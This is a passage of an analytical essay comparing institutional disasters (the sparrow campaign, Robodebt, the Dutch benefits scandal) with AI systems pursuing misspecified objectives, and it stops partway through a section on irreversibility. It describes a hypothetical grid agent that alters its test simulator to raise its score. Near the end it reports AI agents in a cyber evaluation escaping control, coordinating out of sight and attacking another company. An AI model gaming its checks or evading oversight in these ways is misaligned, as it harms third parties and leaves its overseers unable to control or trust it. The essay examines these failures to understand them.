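Scott's critics have mostly attacked what he left out. The economist Brad DeLong complained that Scott had rediscovered Friedrich Hayek's argument about dispersed local knowledge without giving it enough credit. In *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), the anthropologist Fernando Coronil made nearly the opposite complaint, that Scott blamed the state for harms in which capitalism had a large part. Scott had said in his introduction that big companies also simplify and standardise, but nearly all his cases concern governments. Companies do not usually have armies, so it is unclear how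 much of the third condition would apply to them. A more basic problem is that Scott started from disasters and looked for what they shared, so his cases cannot show how often the four conditions were present when things went well.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 Mao Zedong heard from farmers that sparrows were eating their grain, and he put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of their fledglings' diet. One of them, Zhu Xi, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 and had to import new ones after insects multiplied. Mao went ahead anyway, and from 1958 millions of people smashed nests, fired slingshots and banged pots to keep the birds from resting until they died of exhaustion. In two years they killed about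 two billion sparrows.

Historians had long suspected that killing the sparrows worsened the famine of 1959–61, in which an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people died. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so the researchers used climate, soil and modern sightings to estimate how well each county suited the birds. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after the killing, using local records that editors compiled in the 1990s, when there was less pressure to exaggerate.

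Before the campaign, harvest trends were no worse in the counties that suited sparrows. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, did better in the same counties. Frank and colleagues estimate that the loss of the sparrows accounts for about a fifth of the fall in crop output during the famine and nearly two million deaths, 6.5% of the total.

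The number of deaths is less certain than the direction of the effect. When the researchers split the counties in half by suitability, the more suitable half had about 5 extra deaths a year per 1,000 people from 1958 to 1961. When they used the full range of scores for the same years, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though both methods show a jump in 1960, the worst year. The national totals also depend on the assumption that harm rose linearly with suitability.

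Many of these deaths depended on a second mistake. The state took a share of each county's grain, and it raised its demands in the counties that suited sparrows just as harvests there fell. Officials probably expected those harvests to rise once the birds were gone. In 1960 a vice premier still declared that the campaign had plainly worked and that yields were growing. Local governments had been reporting inflated harvests to meet national targets, so he could not have learned of his error from their figures. Frank and colleagues think killing the sparrows would probably not have caused so many deaths without these demands for grain.

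Farmers and leaders alike wanted more to eat, so the failure lay in knowledge of the world rather than in wants. People at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a few streets away, had the missing knowledge, but the leaders had overruled them, so this was also a case of blocked complaints. The leaders also went straight to the largest possible change. Insects had visibly multiplied by 1959, so a trial in one province would probably have revealed the danger within about a year.

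In November 1959 the academy's party secretary sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and the following March Mao replaced sparrows on the list with bedbugs. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to confirm. Rice and wheat harvests returned to their earlier levels around 1964 and 1965. The state could restore the harvests in about five years but could not reverse the deaths, which is the gap between harm and repair that premise 4 describes.

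### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia was a democracy with a free press and independent courts, so it did not meet Scott's third and fourth conditions. Its government still ran an unlawful scheme against hundreds of thousands of people for more than four years.

The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no pay. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system counts A$500 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she receives a demand for A$3,250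 that she does not owe. She then has to prove that she doesn't owe the money, perhaps with payslips from several years ago.

The arithmetic was too simple to count as AI, but automating it let the government make such demands on a huge scale. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge, Bernard Murphy, wrote that it should have been obvious that many people on benefits do not earn a steady wage. He saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

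Later evidence gave some support to both. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed, among other things, a rushed timetable and a "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that developed the scheme. The proposal was one of 51 in a single ministry's budget submission, and ministers usually relied on summaries, so the people formally in charge had little time to examine it. But the commission found that one official had deliberately misled colleagues by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared four of the six people it investigated, including the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

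The sixth person had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. By the end of 2016 the press and the public were attacking the scheme, and in January 2017 the department paused it. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April that it was lawful. Meanwhile, a tribunal that hears appeals about benefits had rejected income averaging in case after case. In approving a second settlement, Beach (2026) held in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that it had certainly become clear by 2017 that the scheme had no legal basis. The government continued the scheme for another two and a half years.

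Robodebt thus began largely in ignorance of the world, including the law, and lasted because complaints did not reach anyone who would act on them. Many of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this second failure. They call for frontline staff to report problems to managers, for the tribunal's rulings to be published, and for departments to be obliged to help the Ombudsman. Ignorance of wants played little part. The government wanted to save money, but the scheme had a net cost of about A$565 million, according to a Royal Commission estimate that the minister Bill Shorten quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

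Australia's power to repair financial harm grew along with its power to cause it, and the government largely returned the money it had taken from 381,000 people. It promised to refund what it had collected and paid A$112 million in the first settlement. It will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, some of it not before mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. But Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to the demands and wrote that no sum could be adequate for the suffering.

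### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had a similar scandal over a longer period. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) recounts that between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, sometimes because of very small mistakes. A hypothetical family that had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of its own contribution might have to repay all €10,000 instead of €200. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the tax office had also picked out risky claims with a self-learning model that gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. This made the tax office an AI-augmented institution, although the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if officials had chosen the families by hand.

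The debts caused harm that the tax office had no reason to want. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as they fell behind, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). That report says 3,104 children were removed from affected families, while the other report gives over 1,600.

Complaints failed here at almost every level. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) describes a parliamentary inquiry that concluded the tax office had acted unlawfully, parliament and the Cabinet had failed citizens, and the courts had not protected them. The highest court for such cases accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a parent could lose an appeal even if she had done nothing worse than misfile a receipt.

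Ignorance of the world was part of the problem, because officials often took an error on a form as evidence of fraud. But this case comes closer than the other two to ignorance of wants. The inquiry blamed a hardened political and social climate, in which politicians had called for toughness on fraud and the tax office acted on those calls. The politicians and officials do not seem to have decided how many innocent families they were willing to ruin to catch one cheat. Better data on fraud would not have answered that question, although hearing about the families earlier might have led politicians to ask it. When the results became public, parliament condemned them, and the government resigned in January 2021.

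Officials also lacked information they needed when they tried to repair the harm. NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reports that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation they had no right to. Officials had assumed that the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so they decided to believe parents who said they had never received one. The ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. Compensating some parents by mistake is a much smaller wrong than taking children from their parents, and it may have been reasonable to accept such mistakes in order to pay the others sooner. Reuniting families has been much harder than paying them. Of the 722 families that asked for help in seeing their children, 30 had received extended visiting rights by early 2024, and in 23 cases the children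 were back home.

The Australian and Dutch cases suggest that Scott's last two conditions are too strict. A country can have strong newspapers, courts and opposition parties while the people a policy hurts are poor, scattered and easy to disbelieve. Their protection seems to depend on whether they can get someone with the power to stop the policy to listen. National freedoms still helped, because journalists, lawyers and members of parliament eventually forced both governments to stop.

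### Smallpox and the ozone layer

The campaign against smallpox superficially resembled the one against sparrows, in that governments set out to wipe out a living thing everywhere and mobilised huge numbers of people to do it. In 1967, when the World Health Organization began its intensified programme, the disease was still infecting more than 10 million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. In terms of the first model, the world began far from its best state, so a rough aim was good enough.

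Doctors began using smallpox vaccine in 1796, long before anyone knew what a virus was. They didn't fully understand the disease, but they were right about the few things they needed to know. The virus had no animal host, and no other species depended on it for food or protection. It also caused a visible rash, so health workers could find cases and see whether their work was succeeding.

The smallpox eradication programme changed its methods when it learned something new. It originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine, so it searched for cases and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped the outbreak, and the programme used the method elsewhere. But the historian Paul Greenough has documented vaccinators in South Asia in the 1970s who broke into homes and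 vaccinated people by force. The vaccinators were right about the vaccine, but if they had been wrong, those people would have had no way to stop them.

The same organisation had less success with malaria. Its eradication campaign, launched in 1955, relied heavily on the insecticide DDT, and mosquitoes evolved resistance to it. People can also carry the parasite without looking ill. In 1969 the organisation gave up worldwide eradication as an immediate goal. The two campaigns had similar aims and the same sponsor, so the difference in results probably owes more to the diseases than to the planners. Still, the malaria campaign saved many lives in some countries, and its organisers could see when it stopped working, so it was not a disaster like the sparrow campaign.

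In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty required regular reviews of the evidence. As the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. Governments also made mistakes. Some replacement gases did not harm the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

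The treaty mostly made companies stop a recent practice, so it moved the atmosphere back towards a state that people had already lived with, whereas killing the sparrows created a state nobody in China had seen. This distinction is useful, but it would not have prevented the original mistake of adopting CFCs. Chemists had welcomed them because they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and in 1930 nobody knew to ask about the ozone layer.

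The Montreal Protocol is also a weaker counterexample to premise 4 than it first appears, because needing consent limits an actor's power. The treaty had worldwide reach, but it acted slowly and needed the consent of many governments, with money to help poorer countries comply. It shows that institutions can safely make very large changes on partial knowledge when others can object and the terms can change. The force used against smallpox is a better test of power without consent, and there the outcome depended on the vaccinators being right.

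### Whether disasters are selected for telling

This argument rests on a few famous cases, such as those in Scott's book and the inquiries into benefits scandals, and cases usually become famous because something went badly wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that governments launch 1,000 large schemes, of which 900 do good and 100 do harm. If historians write about 60 of the harmful schemes and 9 of the good ones, 87% of the schemes people read about will have done harm, compared with 10% of all schemes.

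This kind of selection distorts estimates of how often power goes wrong more than it distorts accounts of how power goes wrong. Frank and colleagues studied a notorious famine, but they had no control over which Chinese counties suited sparrows, so their comparison between counties can still show that killing the birds reduced harvests. It doesn't show how many other mass campaigns did no harm.

Failures may also be undercounted, because institutions that block complaints are good at hiding them. The Dutch fraud hunt went on for years largely unnoticed. Some harmful schemes have probably never had an inquiry, especially in countries where nobody could demand one. A fair test would start with a list of large schemes drawn up before anyone knew the results, and would count all successes and failures, including those that drew little attention.

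It would also have to count the harm done when states do too little. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared China's famine with ordinary mortality in India, where a free press and opposition parties had helped to prevent famines since independence. India's death rate in the 1980s was 12 per 1,000 people a year, compared with 7 in China. They calculated that this difference caused more deaths in India every eight years or so than the famine had caused in China. Those deaths had many causes, including poverty and weak public health care, and can't be traced to a single campaign. China's government had lowered its own death rate before 1958, using much the same powers that it then used against the sparrows.

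## The comparison with machines given the wrong objective

Mao's campaign against sparrows achieved its goal of killing the birds. Writers on AI have long feared that a machine could fail in the same way, by achieving exactly the goal its makers gave it. When that goal differs from what the makers want, these writers call it a misspecified objective. They usually assume that the makers know what they want but fail to tell the machine. Premise 1 is more pessimistic, because it implies that the makers may not know what they want.

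In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined an army that uses a learning machine to decide when to fire its missiles. Nobody could train the machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose actions that counted as a victory under those rules but led to the country's destruction.

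Wiener also worried that a machine may work so fast that its owners understand what it did only after it has finished. In one example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory but did not know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Australia's ministers were in a similar situation with Robodebt, which they could have ended at any time.

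Wiener's advice was to make certain, before starting such a machine, that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". This only helps people who can tell what they really desire. He came close to this difficulty at the end of the paper, where he described science as an incomplete knowledge "of the world and of ourselves" and said that having it does not always justify rushing to use new powers. His description of science contains premises 1 and 2, but he did not develop them.

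### A measure pushed too far

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a machine with an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and is better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that counts only some of the features, and the robot increases its score as far as resources allow.

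In an invented example, a hospital has a budget of 10 to divide between new appointments, *a*, and follow-up appointments, *b*. The true value of its work is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the first unit of either kind matters much more than the tenth. A machine allocates the budget but measures only *a*.

| | New appointments (the machine's score) | Follow-ups | True value |
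|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with 3 units unspent | 2 | 5 | 2.30 |
| After the machine spends the spare units | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| After it takes 4 units from follow-ups | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| After it takes nearly all the rest | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The machine helps at first by spending idle money. After that, every new appointment replaces a follow-up, and once *a* passes about 8.9 the patients are worse off than when the machine started. The true value then falls without limit as *b* approaches zero. The machine's score rises throughout, so a manager who looked only at the score would think the results were improving every year.

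Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any incomplete objective, however the machine pursues it, if two conditions hold. First, every sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad. This would fail if the true value were simply *a* + *b*, because new appointments could then fully replace follow-ups. The total would rise from 7 to 10 and stay there even if every follow-up disappeared. Second, at least one feature that the objective leaves out must be able to fall low enough to matter. This would fail if the law guaranteed 2 units of follow-ups. The machine would have to stop at (8, 2), where the true value is 2.77, still higher than at the start. A minimum standard for things nobody measures can therefore make a crude target fairly safe.

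The two researchers also looked for remedies. One is to make the robot leave everything outside its objective unchanged. With follow-ups fixed at 5, the machine would stop at (5, 5), the best possible result. But it is hard to tell a machine not to affect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Another remedy is to let the person change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This reliably makes her better off only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world too quickly for her to react. The second condition is Wiener's point about speed in mathematical form. A manager who checks after every unit the machine takes from follow-ups will catch it at (6, 4), where the true value is still 3.18. One who checks after every four units will find it at (9, 1).

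The manager in this model can recognise a bad result. But if she also overlooks follow-up appointments, or has grown used to patients losing their sight, frequent checks will not help her.

### Goodhart's law

The hospital example is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people pursue it hard as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had looked reliable broke down when the government tried to use them for control.

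In the extreme form of Goodhart's law, which writers on AI call extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the real aim well in ordinary conditions but hardly at all when pushed to its limit. When pupils sit an exam in the normal way, those with higher scores usually know more. But a pupil can also get a perfect score by stealing the answers. A search through every way of raising the score will eventually find that method, which a pupil who considers only ways of studying never would, so a perfect score from such a search is poor evidence of learning.

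*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an electricity company that asks a highly capable AI agent to run the software for its grid, and scores the agent on the number of power cuts and on regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent therefore raises the permitted readings and alters the simulator so that its software still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that took random actions would probably cause only minor problems, because even getting a software change accepted takes skill.

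Their main theorem shows that a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what people want. *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might turn out to be. *D* is the relative entropy, a standard measure of difference, between a safe result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If *p* is one in a million, a safe result scores 0.5 out of 1, and an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, then *D* is about 2.3 and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photo.

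That number is not alarming, so the theorem is worrying only if good outcomes are far rarer or harder to reach than in this invented case. Marklund and colleagues think they are, and suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although someone who hates one blackout will presumably hate the next. A second version allows for groups of similar outcomes, but only if the groups are unrelated. Nobody has measured how well real preferences fit either version.

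The theorem applies to objectives that are based on results and that nobody changes later. It does not cover objectives based on the actions themselves, such as an instruction to imitate what people do. An institution makes a similar choice when it decides whether to give its staff a target to hit or a procedure to follow.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they named Goldilocks' Law. However little information people supply, some objective improves on doing nothing useful, provided the agent pursues it with enough restraint. In the hospital example, the restrained machine stops near (5, 5). An institution may do more good by pursuing a poor target half-heartedly than by pursuing it very effectively.

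### Whether the argument spares human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that human values are fragile. If a powerful machine shared all of them except the dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. He thinks the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it were shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail.

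The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, asked why this argument wouldn't also apply to human beings, since their values differ slightly from one another too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with bliss repeated endlessly, which Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. Among utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on well-being, some want as much happiness as possible and others care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

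If small differences in values ruin everything, each person should regard almost everybody else as dangerous, just as she would a machine with the wrong objective. She should even distrust her future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with unlimited power than a machine with an arbitrary goal would, so he suspects the argument for fragility needs more support than it has.

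One weakness, which the researcher Katja Grace pointed out, is that "slightly wrong" can mean many things. A face without a nose does not look human, but software that learns to draw faces almost never leaves out the nose. Software that learns values may be just as unlikely to leave out boredom. Another possible answer is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

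His main reply is that much of the danger comes from giving unlimited power to anybody, human or machine. People have never needed exactly the same values to live together, because they have relied on elections, courts, rival groups and the fact that nobody is strong enough to impose a complete plan on everyone else. They have therefore not had to find out what their neighbours would do with total control. He warned that having many powers instead of one is not enough, because people could still fare badly in a world divided among AI systems that are all indifferent to them.

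A reader of the essay thought this worry could be taken too far. If adding powerful agents with different values always made a person worse off, population growth would harm her. Yet a world of 8 billion people is probably no worse to live in than one of 800 million. Population growth may be different because none of the 8 billion has much power over the rest.

Carlsmith's essay supports the argument about institutions more than the usual argument about machines. A health ministry always has a slightly wrong idea of what is good for its patients. That is tolerable while patients can complain, vote or go elsewhere, but much less so if the ministry can do as it likes.

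### Values in unfamiliar situations

A person's values may stop working when her circumstances change, even if she has nobody to disagree with. The computer engineer Wei Dai, whose posts appear in the LessWrong collection *Human-AI Safety*, drew this conclusion in 2018 from the way machine learning systems fail. A system that learns to recognise animals from photographs taken in daylight may label photographs taken at night almost at random. Dai suspects that human moral judgement has the same weakness, because people developed it from a narrow range of familiar cases.

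Dai gave the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. Is it wrong for the player to switch the game off? Is it still wrong if she saves it first, or saves it but never means to restart it? What if the same computer is running a second copy with identical creatures? Most people have no settled feelings about such cases. Leaving the game on for ever is not a safe answer either, because if the creatures don't matter, it wastes resources that could do some good.

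An AI system that sincerely tried to help could make this problem worse. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt. While trying to discover what they most want, it might find something they cannot resist but would not endorse, as addictive games already do in a small way. It might also produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument, and asking people whether they approved would not reveal the mistake, because they would say yes.

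Dai added that others could cause the same failures on purpose, and that defence may be harder than attack. A manipulator can easily check whether someone has adopted a new opinion, but protecting that person requires telling manipulation from useful information, which is much more difficult.

Other researchers replied that people are better protected than image classifiers. A person can notice that she is confused and stop to think, and human reasoning has worked in cities and laboratories very different from the places where humans evolved. Feelings and reasoning can also check each other. Someone whose theory of society requires killing a whole class of people may hold back because it feels wrong. Dai agreed that this helps but noted that the two can fail together, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted.

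A more basic objection is that a person's values cannot be wrong in a new situation, because they are the standard for judging what is right for her. This holds if her values are whatever she says at the time, but not if they are what she would endorse after careful thought, since she can easily say something different before she has done the thinking. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that gives people reason to distrust them. If these arguments are right, even careful thought may start from the wrong values. Dale and Saad do not think it is obvious what AI should follow instead.

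Dai's claim is an analogy, and nobody has tested it directly. The experiments on preferences give it some support, because people who price one bet higher and then choose the other give inconsistent answers even about something as familiar as money. The claim matters most for institutions that create new situations. A government deciding how to treat conscious software cannot rely on ordinary judgement the way a council can when deciding whether to repair a bridge.

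### How exact the aim must be

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against the view that many different futures are about equally good. If that view were true, slightly wrong values would do little damage. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve. By their definition, a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better.

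They describe a future in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, war has ended and nature has recovered. Even this future might miss most of what was possible. Its people might own conscious digital beings and treat them as tools. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and build a world full of pleasure when achievement and friendship mattered more, or the reverse. Everyone living there could still feel that nothing was missing.

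MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such flaws do so much harm because a future's value is like a product of several factors. If there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 1 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has an average of 0.82, but the product is only 0.1. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. If all five scores are random and independent, the expected product is about 0.03, and only about one future in a thousand reaches 0.48.

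The result depends heavily on multiplying the scores. If people can make up for less of one good with more of another, averaging the scores may be more accurate. The model also has no negative scores, although a future full of cruelty would be worse than no future at all. This omission matters for premise 4, because a mistaken civilisation with great power could do harm, while in the model it only wastes an opportunity. With a hundred random factors instead of five, the expected value would be less than one part in a billion billion billion, which suggests the model is too crude to settle how narrow the target is.

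MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue more generally that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning they count very few futures as nearly ideal, whereas "easygoing" views count many. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A view that caps how much good things can add avoids this result. But if it counts bad things separately, one star system's worth of misery among 10²² stars can spoil an otherwise excellent future.

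A reader could instead take these results as a reason to doubt the views. Few people would trade the future of a hundred billion happy people for a coin toss with extinction on one side, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit their conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

A policy can also fall short of the best without doing harm. A town that gets clean water but not a perfect life has not suffered a disaster, and the hospital's patients gain from any division of the budget between (5, 5) and about (8.9, 1.1). The narrow target therefore adds little to the case against ordinary policies. It matters more for decisions that would permanently settle the future, where falling short might mean losing the better options.

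### Reading wants from behaviour

If people cannot state what they want, a machine might try to infer it from their behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can never determine what a person wants. A person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

The shoppers who tended to choose the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings illustrate the problem. At least three explanations fit a shopper who always does this:

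- She wants the best stockings, and has a bias towards the pair she looks at last.
- She wants the pair on the right, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid the pair on the right, and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.

All three predict the same choices, so watching her buy another thousand pairs would not help tell them apart. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a planner *p* turns a set of goals *R* into behaviour, and many combinations of *p* and *R* produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner that always does the best thing for *R* acts exactly like one that always does the worst thing for the opposite goals.

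When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not solve the problem, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A machine can treat a person as perfectly rational, with no account of her biases, by taking whatever she did as what she wanted. The true explanation is probably more complicated, since it has to describe both what she wants and all the ways she fails to act on it.

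The machine therefore needs assumptions that do not come from watching behaviour, such as that people usually mean what they say, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and nobody would take the third explanation of the shopper seriously. The theorem does not rule out machines learning a great deal about what people want once someone has supplied the assumptions.

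The choice of assumptions matters most where people disagree. A student who spends three hours a day on TikTok may want to, or she may have a habit she would like to break. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to prefer the first. Her own account would help, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that she might be wrong about her reasons.

### When uncertainty makes a machine defer

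A machine that is unsure what people want could still be safe if it let them stop it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied when a machine would allow this, using a simple model, the off-switch game. In the game, a robot has a plan but does not know whether it is good for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

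Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If she knows whether the plan is good, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 6, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. A robot that aims only at her benefit will therefore let her decide whether to switch it off, even without a separate instruction to obey her.

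The result changes if she makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that she stops a good plan or allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan expects 9 from acting and 9.5 − 10*e* from waiting, so it defers only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

Deference in this game thus depends on the robot being unsure and on the human knowing better. Premise 1 casts doubt on the second condition. If people often misjudge what they want, a robot that has noticed this has less reason to defer to them. The robot will also become more certain as it learns more about them. Less deference may be fine if the robot is right, but its confidence could be mistaken, for instance because none of the possibilities it considers includes what the human actually cares about.

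Officials can reason in the same way. If they think a policy almost certainly benefits people who do not understand it, giving those people a veto will seem to do more harm than good. China's leaders were confident in their policy on sparrows and overruled the biologists who knew better. This is a reason to give people a right to object regardless of how confident the government or the machine is.

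### A company surprised by its own agents

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

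The explainer *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that investigators had data on 1,206 agents, about 700 of which showed signs of taking part. At least 20 agents considered in their written reasoning whether to join in the attack or other cheating. The explainer also includes three quotations in which agents wondered whether to warn a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

Both of Wiener's worries apply. OpenAI wanted to learn what its agents could do and used a test score as a proxy. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the company said the agents had been searching for a solution to the test. If so, they tried to succeed by means the test was not supposed to include.

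OpenAI also took a week to notice, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report cited by Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face's staff and software had detected and stopped it on their side. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's team made its discovery late.

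The incident is good evidence for premise 2, because a company with unusual expertise misjudged what its own system would do. It is not evidence for premise 1, since OpenAI surely knew it did not want its agents to break into another company.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The machine in the hospital example has nobody to oppose it, but Hugging Face had a security team and reasons to stop the attack. Real institutions usually face others that can resist them, expose them or offer people an alternative. Rivals are less help if they all pursue the same measure. If several social media companies earn money from the time people spend on their apps, competition may make each try harder to increase that time.

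Institutions also contain people who disagree. Vasili Arkhipov refused to launch a torpedo, and the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. No part of the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives any weight to the features its objective leaves out, whereas nearly everyone who works in a hospital cares whether patients go blind. Their concern does not always prevail, as when the staff of the English eye hospital cancelled appointments, but it makes the worst results less likely.

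Most institutions are not very good at pursuing a single goal, either. They run short of money, change leaders, and have to satisfy ministers, courts and unions that want different things. England's hospitals sacrificed some follow-ups to treat new patients sooner, but not all, so they were probably closer to (6, 4) than to (9.9, 0.1). By Goldilocks' Law, this kind of weakness can be a protection. Institutions can also change their targets, as governments did when they tightened the limits on CFCs, whereas the theorems about catastrophe assume a fixed objective.

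In some ways institutions are harder to correct than the machines in these models. An engineer can read a robot's objective, but nobody wrote down how many innocent families the Dutch tax office should be willing to ruin to catch one cheat. An institution can also punish people who report its mistakes, or persuade the public to want what it already plans to do.

How well the comparison holds will therefore change as institutions hand more of their work to software. A clerk who books appointments may notice that the hospital has cancelled the same man's eye examination three times and move him to the front of the queue without asking anyone. But a program that fills every free slot with a new patient will move him up only if someone has designed it to handle cases like his.

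## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

A hospital that cancels a man's eye examination can book him another, but if he loses his sight before then, the managers may learn exactly what they did wrong and still be unable to help him. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much irreversibility should matter to someone who has to decide now and expects to know more later.

### The price of acting early

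*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies the decision to develop a natural area that nobody could afterwards restore. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers found that an irreversible act has an added drawback if waiting would bring knowledge, because whoever acts now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

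In a hypothetical example, a government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. The dam has a 60% chance of turning out well, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, which is worth −12.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
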